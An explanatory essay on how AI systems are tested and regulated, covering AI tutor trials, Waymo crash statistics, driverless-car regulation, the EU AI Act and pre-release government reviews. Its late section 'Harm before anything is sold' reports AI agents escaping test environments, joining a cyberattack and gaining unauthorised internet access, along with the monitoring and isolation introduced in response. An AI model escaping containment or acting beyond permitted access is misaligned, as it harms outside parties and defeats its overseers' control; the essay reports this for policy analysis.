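A test on stored mammograms can measure how well an AI system ranks them by risk, but not how a radiologist reads an image after seeing the score, or whether one radiologist with AI can replace two without it. The MASAI trial, funded by public bodies and a cancer charity, tested the whole procedure. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results do not support removing radiologists. Results might also differ in a country with different equipment or less experienced readers.

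### AI tutors in three settings

Early experiments with AI tutors were promising. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes one in which Harvard students who used a purpose-built physics tutor learned about twice as much, on an immediate test, as those in an active-learning class. But such experiments were short, and most studied students who were already working with a tutor. Three larger randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary courses.

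| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils needing extra maths help in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tool | Google's Gemini in its tutoring mode | Khan Academy exercises with the tutor Khanmigo | A course assistant built on GPT-4o |
| Use | In pairs, in lessons planned by teachers | During daily support sessions | Optional |
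| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual support sessions, often with other software | Similar courses without the assistant |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Outcome | Maths test written by an outside company | The school district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 within the same course |

The Sierra Leone trial found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect may be much smaller or larger. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how the trial achieved this result. Teachers set the goals for each lesson, wrote opening questions for Gemini and led a discussion afterwards. Because of this, 69% of pupils reached the planned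 12 hours of use.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above the average, but only 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below it. If a country adopted the tool to help struggling pupils, its average scores could therefore rise while those pupils gained little. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks, so the result combines the effects of two models.

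Pupils in Tennessee could open the tutor with one click but seldom wrote to it. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote.

Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises may account for all of them. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. That estimate is reasonable for a school that can keep pupils in the programme, but the lower figure better predicts the result of offering it to everyone in a district, since some pupils leave partway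 through. Neither figure separates the effect of the AI tutor from that of the exercises.

The Maryland result is harder to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer the assistant. In sections that offered it, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course, and participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were an estimated 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have drawn students away from other course activities.

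Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever used it, and 40% of those had only one session. If the assistant affected only its users, their grades would have to fall by around two standard deviations or more to produce the trial's averages, which is not believable. Instructors may have taught differently once they had the assistant. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance in how they taught or graded, which is a serious possibility with so few instructors. The trial is a reason for caution about offering such an assistant, but it is weak evidence that using one harms learning.

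The assistant did little tutoring. By default it gave direct answers, and only two instructors ended the term with the setting that guided students towards an answer. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) instead helped instructors design tools for their own classes, such as practice questions and role-play exercises. In the trial of 7,200 students, scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on supervised exams without AI. Course participation did not change detectably.

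The Sierra Leone trial and the one across 19 universities are consistent with the idea that AI tutors work when teachers shape how students use them. They do not establish it, because the products, students, subjects and measures of success all differed, and nobody randomly assigned the amount of teacher involvement across these trials. Human support also did not help in every case. In two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), encouragement from an adult increased pupils' use of an AI reading tutor by one to four minutes a week but did not improve their results.

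Data from use can also mislead when there is no comparison group. Liu studied another tutor, Goblins, with 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, but more motivated pupils may have practised more. A company that tracked only its own customers could easily mistake such a difference for proof that its product worked.

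### Four causes of the gap

These cases involve four different causes, and some are much easier to find before sale than others.

| Cause | Example | How a developer could look for it before wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Epic's second sepsis model was less accurate at the two large academic referral hospitals than at the two sites that included community or safety net hospitals | Run the system on stored records from varied sites |
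| Equipment and surroundings | Thai nurses photographed eyes in poor light | Test with the customer's own cameras and rooms |
| Workflow | Hospitals differed in how quickly they had blood counts for the sepsis model | Observe a pilot at several sites |
| Human response | Tennessee pupils seldom asked the tutor for help | Run a trial with real users for long enough to see their habits |

External validation on stored data deals well with the first cause and would have revealed much of what was wrong with the first sepsis model, but not that pupils ignore a chat window. TORTUS AI similarly cited its users' habits to explain the context filter's weak results on real consultations in the AI Airlock.

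The causes can also combine. At a hospital where the sepsis model is less accurate, nurses receive more false alarms and may start to ignore the correct ones too. A better model would help, and so might silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. But if staff had never learned what the alerts meant, retraining the model would not help patients.

Suppose a hospital using the applicant-ranking tool finds that fewer qualified women are reaching interviews. The tool may rank people with career breaks too low, or the software that reads CVs may lose dates from one common layout. Recruiters may start on the list before the last applications arrive, or read only the first ten names. Any of these problems would produce the same interview figures, but each needs a different remedy.

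The hospital can tell them apart only if it has kept the applications, the rankings and a record of which applications recruiters opened, as well as the final figures. In Tennessee, the test scores alone would have suggested that the tutor was weak, and only the message logs showed that most pupils had hardly used it.

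## How much use does it take to show that a system is safe?

The Tennessee researchers could see within months how seldom pupils wrote to their tutor. The risk of fatal road crashes takes much longer to measure because they are so rare. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so a driverless car could be several times as dangerous as a human driver and still complete a year of testing without killing anyone. Companies have since driven enough miles without a human at the wheel to show what evidence from use can establish and how it can mislead.

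### RAND's calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the target was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence.

The method is the one behind the ranking tool's 300 error-free cases, except that each mile now counts as a case. With p as the human death rate per mile, the same formula gives:

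n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than twelve years to drive that far. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

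This is also the least demanding version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles, and if two die, about 578 million. Even then, the company has shown only that its cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer, the company would need more than 10 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving any improvement.

Injuries are much easier to study. In 2013 there were about 77 for every 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

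Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate that self-driving cars were safe before release, because the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at 170.7 million six months earlier. At that pace, Waymo passed RAND's 275 million in early July. Most of the evidence that RAND's test required therefore came from running a taxi service for the public.

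Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

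| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

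The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for counts of rare events. They account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they understate the uncertainty.

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers has become much more reliable as Waymo has driven more miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's figure was based on about three crashes in 7.1 million miles, so its true rate could have been as high as 1.2. With many more miles, the rate is now 0.67, which is somewhat higher than first reported but still supports the conclusion that Waymo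 has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Waymo's researchers later published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks, and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo uses the same methods for the larger total.

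The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo was in 81% fewer injury crashes, which closely matches the company's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 59% and 75%.

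The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. So a city considering the service should not assume that it will get the average result.

### Injuries and deaths

Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where it operates. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and an independent group has found almost the same reduction.

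The crash record alone cannot yet show the same for deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to test for a difference, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would only just be reaching RAND's threshold, and a single death would raise the threshold well above it. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it may be the wrong benchmark for a city taxi.

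The injury results still make it likely that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile. Speeding, drinking and distraction are major causes of fatal crashes. A computer doesn't drink or get distracted, and it can be programmed to keep to the speed limit. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the drivers who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other drivers. But Waymo ran the simulation itself and included only crashes that humans had caused, so the results could not reveal a rare software fault that kills people in a way no human driver would.

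### Roads and conditions the company chose

Waymo decides where to offer its service, and its current cities have little snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Comparing them with local drivers is fair, but it provides little evidence of how safely they would drive in a Minneapolis winter. The adjustment for location also doesn't account for the time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages, and crashes are more common late at night.

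Problems can arise when a company moves beyond the conditions in which it gathered its evidence, as Waymo did on freeways. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals.

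Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no crashes or injuries, so the ban does not contradict the injury figures, which cover surface streets. But a regulator who watched only crash rates would have had nothing to act on until a car hit a road worker.

Another difference is that a driverless taxi often travels between passengers with nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has somebody in it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crashes from several companies and found that about half the driverless cars were empty. In a sample of 167 more serious driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. When Jang counted only crashes in which the driverless car had somebody inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

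Including miles driven with no one in the car weakens the injury comparison, but probably not by much in Waymo's case. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by 82%, as injury crashes did. A company could settle the matter by publishing its mileage with and without passengers.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo compares its cars with the average of all local drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or driving a car with bad brakes. This is the right comparison for predicting what happens when Waymo replaces a typical trip, but it sets a lower bar than a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers that would make this possible.

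Part of the advantage could also come from comparing new cars with old ones. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo checked this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

When comparing driverless taxis with human drivers, confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can distort the result more than the choice of which human drivers to compare against. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A driverless taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe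 as they are.

The benchmark also depends on how researchers handle unreported crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without a correction for these crashes, the injury rate for human drivers would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%. The human rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to erase the difference. Disputes over benchmarks affect the estimate of how much safer Waymo is on these streets, but they are unlikely to reverse the result.

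### What the companies report

US companies must report driverless crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how many miles they drove. Of the companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo supplied its driverless mileage. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without its mileage. Waymo's results therefore can't support a general claim that driverless cars are safe, especially since a company with bad results has a reason not to volunteer its mileage.

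Crash reports need a lot of cleaning before researchers can use them. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the remaining incidents because, for instance, the car was not on a public road or a human was driving. Researchers then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the other 736 crashes to the police. Jang applied a similar standard using a language model and got about 27%, including doubtful cases. If the share of Waymo's crashes judged reportable rose in proportion, its 68% reduction would become roughly 60%.

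The reporting rules changed in June 2025, which makes crash counts harder to compare over time. For example, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequences. A fall in reported minor crashes after that date could therefore reflect the new threshold rather than better driving.

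The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle, according to the recorded point of contact. When Jang used a language model to classify these crashes from the companies' descriptions, the result was the same in only seven. Some descriptions also leave out facts entered elsewhere on the form, including nearly a fifth of airbag deployments. This may not be deliberate, but a researcher who relied on the descriptions alone would get too favourable a picture.

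### Software that changes while the miles accumulate

RAND's calculation assumes that the car stays the same from the first mile to the last. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an online discussion in which Lorenzo Strigini points out that the inference also assumes an unchanging pattern of use. Waymo regularly updates its software and hardware, and it has expanded to new cities.

Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its system because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of its service, and recent versions account for much of the total because the fleet has grown quickly. But the combined data can't show that a new update is safe.

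How long it takes to show that a new version is safe depends on the harm being measured. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers on the same streets have a serious-injury crash about once every 5 million miles, so a month without one could be enough to show that a new version was no worse than they are on this measure. For deaths, RAND's test would take about sixteen months, even if there were none. If Waymo replaces its software more often than that, no version will drive enough miles to pass the test.

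Some faults are too specific to affect any of these rates. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin. The corrected software had already reached the whole fleet by 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the whole fleet had the new software.

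Waymo drove much more after the fix than in the preceding months, so a larger number of incidents does not prove that the update had no effect. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. But the update clearly did not solve the problem. Waymo reported no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in the crash statistics.

Real-world driving showed that the system needed to be tested with a stopped school bus, and engineers can now repeat that test on a track for every new version.

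### What Cruise left out

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The DMV said the company had first shown officials footage that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time. Cruise had also left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

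The omission would hardly have affected a crash rate, because Cruise had reported the crash and a database would have counted one collision with an injury either way. But an investigator who had only the first half of the footage would have seen a car brake after a human driver caused an accident. The second half showed that the software had failed to recognise a person under the car, a fault that every other car in the fleet might share.

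A regulator therefore needs its own access to the original video, sensor data and logs, as well as the company's account of them. This access raises privacy concerns because the recordings show passengers and passers-by, and a small agency can't watch them all. It could examine every serious crash and a random sample of the rest. Companies would then have to assume that the agency might check any report they filed.

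### Approval, permits and self-certification

Governments use this evidence in different ways. US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards, and NHTSA then investigates defects and can order recalls. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes but do not test whether a computer can drive. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA, when proposing changes to the brake standard, called it "an independent question" whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation.

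In June 2026, NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary national programme for driverless cars. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak. The federal approach thus relies heavily on learning from use. It can work quickly when reports arrive, but only after the cars are on the road. In May 2026, for instance, NHTSA used crash reports and footage to open an investigation into how the cars of another company, Avride, changed lanes and responded to obstacles in Texas.

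California's DMV requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a human safety driver, testing them without a driver, and deploying them to the public. A separate commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Each stage exposes more people to the cars, but only after the company has gained some experience. But miles driven with a safety driver are limited evidence of how safe the cars are without one, because the driver may prevent crashes that would have revealed a fault.

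The state can also use the permits to respond proportionately. It suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations, but it barred Waymo only from freeways and let its city service continue.

In Europe, an authority normally has to approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. In the diesel emissions scandal, Volkswagen exploited such approval by installing software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during that test. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess by driving cars with portable measuring equipment, and US authorities made the deception public in September 2015. Europe was already developing an on-road test because diesel cars were known to pollute more in traffic than in the laboratory. It made this test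 binding for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later, alongside the laboratory test. A manufacturer can still try to detect the road test, but changing traffic, hills and weather make it harder to recognise.

The new United Nations rules on automated driving combine several kinds of evidence. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and test the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It must then submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report on their performance.

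| | US federal rules | California | UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public use | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | The state issues permits in stages | The manufacturer submits audits, tests and a safety case |
| During use | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Crash reports and limits on permits | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer |
| Main weakness | No prior test of driving ability | Safety drivers can hide faults | Few fixed pass marks |

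The UN rules exist in two versions with different legal effects. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries established on 24 June 2026 with the support of the United States, China and the EU. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country must then start its own process for adopting the rules into national law, so the vote did not change US law.

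The second version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation is still a draft as of early December 2026, but it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force about a month after it was published.

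Both versions require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but also vaguer. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers could use different methods to interpret "competent and careful" but would explain how they had done so. An authority will therefore need enough expertise to recognise when a manufacturer has chosen an undemanding method.

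The monitoring reports will also come from the manufacturer, as Cruise's did. But the rules require each car to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight. If national authorities can read that data directly, they could see that a car stopped after a collision and then moved again, even if the company left this out of its report.

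## Can either approach handle general-purpose models?

A ranking tool and a driverless taxi each have one job, but a general-purpose model can do many and fit into many products. The language model that reads CVs for the ranking tool might also write software, explain a blood test or help somebody break into a company's network. An assessor therefore has no single intended purpose to check the model against, and a researcher has no single setting in which to test it.

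### A product without a purpose

A model that drafts wedding speeches and summarises contracts has no single intended purpose, so "accurate" has no fixed meaning for it. A developer could state a purpose as broad as "helping users with tasks", but then almost any use would fall within it.

The developer could instead list the uses and test each one. Running the 300-case test on a thousand uses would take 300,000 cases, and if the model's true error rate were 1% in every use, about 50 uses would still show no errors by chance. Users would also soon think of uses that are not on the list.

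Field trials have a similar problem because each one covers only particular uses and settings. The hospital could test the ranking tool because it had vacancies to assign at random and recruiters who could judge the results. A trial of a general-purpose model at the same hospital might show whether it improves discharge letters, but not how it affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Even within education, the results for AI tutors varied widely between settings.

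A random sample of real conversations can show what people use a model for, but it is a poor way to find rare, dangerous requests. If one conversation in 100,000 involves somebody planning a serious attack, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

One solution is to assess the products built on the model, as the AI Act does with the ranking tool. This works less well when nobody builds a separate product. If a hospital recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the hospital may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. The hospital would then need a technical file for a model whose training data it has never seen.

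### What the AI Act requires instead

The Act therefore also regulates the models themselves. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society that could spread through the many products using a model. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

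These providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Its signatories must all examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

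Limiting the assessment to a short list of harms makes it manageable without a list of uses. But the list leaves out most everyday failures, such as a tool ranking people with career breaks too low. Whoever builds or uses the tool remains responsible for those failures.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. So the language model inside the ranking tool may already be subject to enforceable rules, although the high-risk rules for the tool itself do not apply until December 2027.

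No authority has to approve a model before release. A company that signs the code normally sends the Commission a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model. Following the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of conformity.

Much therefore depends on companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the Act and uses legal computing thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, because new laws increasingly rely on such documents to hold companies accountable. A regulator can catch a company breaking specific commitments in its framework, but a vague framework contains few of them.

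### Would drug-style approval work?

Some people want a stronger check, modelled on the FDA's approval of new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether this would suit frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a firm must run tests before it can take the next step, such as selling the product, and the regulator can veto that step based on the results.

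A regulator's power to require testing and its power to withhold approval reinforce each other. A drug company tests more thoroughly because the regulator demands more evidence than the company would need to persuade itself. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because much of its future profit depends on drugs that still need approval. The EU's rules for general-purpose models require testing but do not make release depend on the regulator's approval.

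Approval works for drugs partly because of conditions that developed over many decades. The table compares those conditions with the state of frontier AI as Carpenter and Ezell describe it.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model whose risks change when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools |
| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor for each drug | A few well-known developers, but many other companies that modify or deploy models |
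| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, counted in large samples | Harms that may never have happened before, with no established warning signs |
| Visible testing | Registered trials that the regulator can follow | Private tests that the developer may not document or share |
| Visible development | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely | Large training runs may be detectable from their use of computing power, but smaller projects are easier to hide |

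Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the measurement of risk the greatest obstacles. A drug regulator can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but nobody can run a trial that gives a model to some societies and withholds it from others. Experts can imagine disasters and test for them, as bank regulators do in stress tests, but the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

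The first condition seems easier to meet than the measurement problem is to solve. A regulator could treat each version of a model as a separate product and require a new test after any major change, though this would be slow and would not cover changes other companies make to the model. Measurement has improved since 2024, especially for hacking, where testers can see whether a model takes over a simulated network. Such tests show what the model can do, but the probability that somebody will use it for an attack also depends on who has access, what safeguards the developer adds and how well potential victims defend themselves.

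Drug regulation also shows how easily follow-up after approval can fail. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that approved models on the promise of later evidence would need a way to make companies produce it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The United States began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from sale, and added review before sale in the 1930s after further crises and scientific advances. They suggest that lighter rules for AI could similarly teach governments how to test it. But they warn that learning by experience is dangerous if the first bad experience is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

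### Harm before anything is sold

An AI model may be dangerous before it goes on sale, unlike a failed drug, which can sit in a laboratory without hurting anybody. Someone could steal the model. Developers also now train and test models by letting them run code and use other software, so a model that escapes the restrictions on a test can affect outsiders months before its developer plans to sell it.

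Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that in July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents got out of their closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions by agents it was testing, some of which affected government websites.

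OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company paused some training for two weeks and introduced stricter isolation and wider automated monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

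Despite the new controls, a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October after an investigation and further security work. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its new safeguards. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that frontier models now train without a live internet connection, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the barriers, but admits that it cannot guarantee the barriers will hold.

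The September incident appears to have done much less damage than the July attack. But it occurred after the company tightened its controls in response to that attack, so a one-off inspection in August might have approved safeguards that failed a month later.

Independent testing can cause accidents too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes how a Meta model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports a similar error in an outside test of an Anthropic model. A law that required more tests before sale without setting security rules for the testers could therefore cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

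A check at the point of sale comes too late for these risks, and the AI Act covers them only partly. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The code of practice calls for signatories to assess risks during development as well, but a company could train a dangerous model and never sell it.

An earlier check would need different evidence, because an assessor can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The assessor could inspect the barriers around the training run, the monitoring and the results from smaller models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Ideally this would become a full safety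 case like those in aviation. The documentation would be more convincing if somebody outside the company could reject it.

A company's internal use of a model can also provide evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This tested the model in real use while putting fewer people at risk, although an AI company's staff are not typical users.

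### Government tests before release

The United States has a voluntary review. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. TechTarget cites reports that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days.

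The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The government can warn a developer about what it finds, but the order gives it no power to stop a release. The review also concentrates on hacking, so a model could go through it without being checked for bad medical advice.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* could report nothing about its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that officials had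 largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn from them, but this doesn't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. Liu, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. Such centres can handle classified material and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would be able to catch the NSA's mistakes without publishing the tests.

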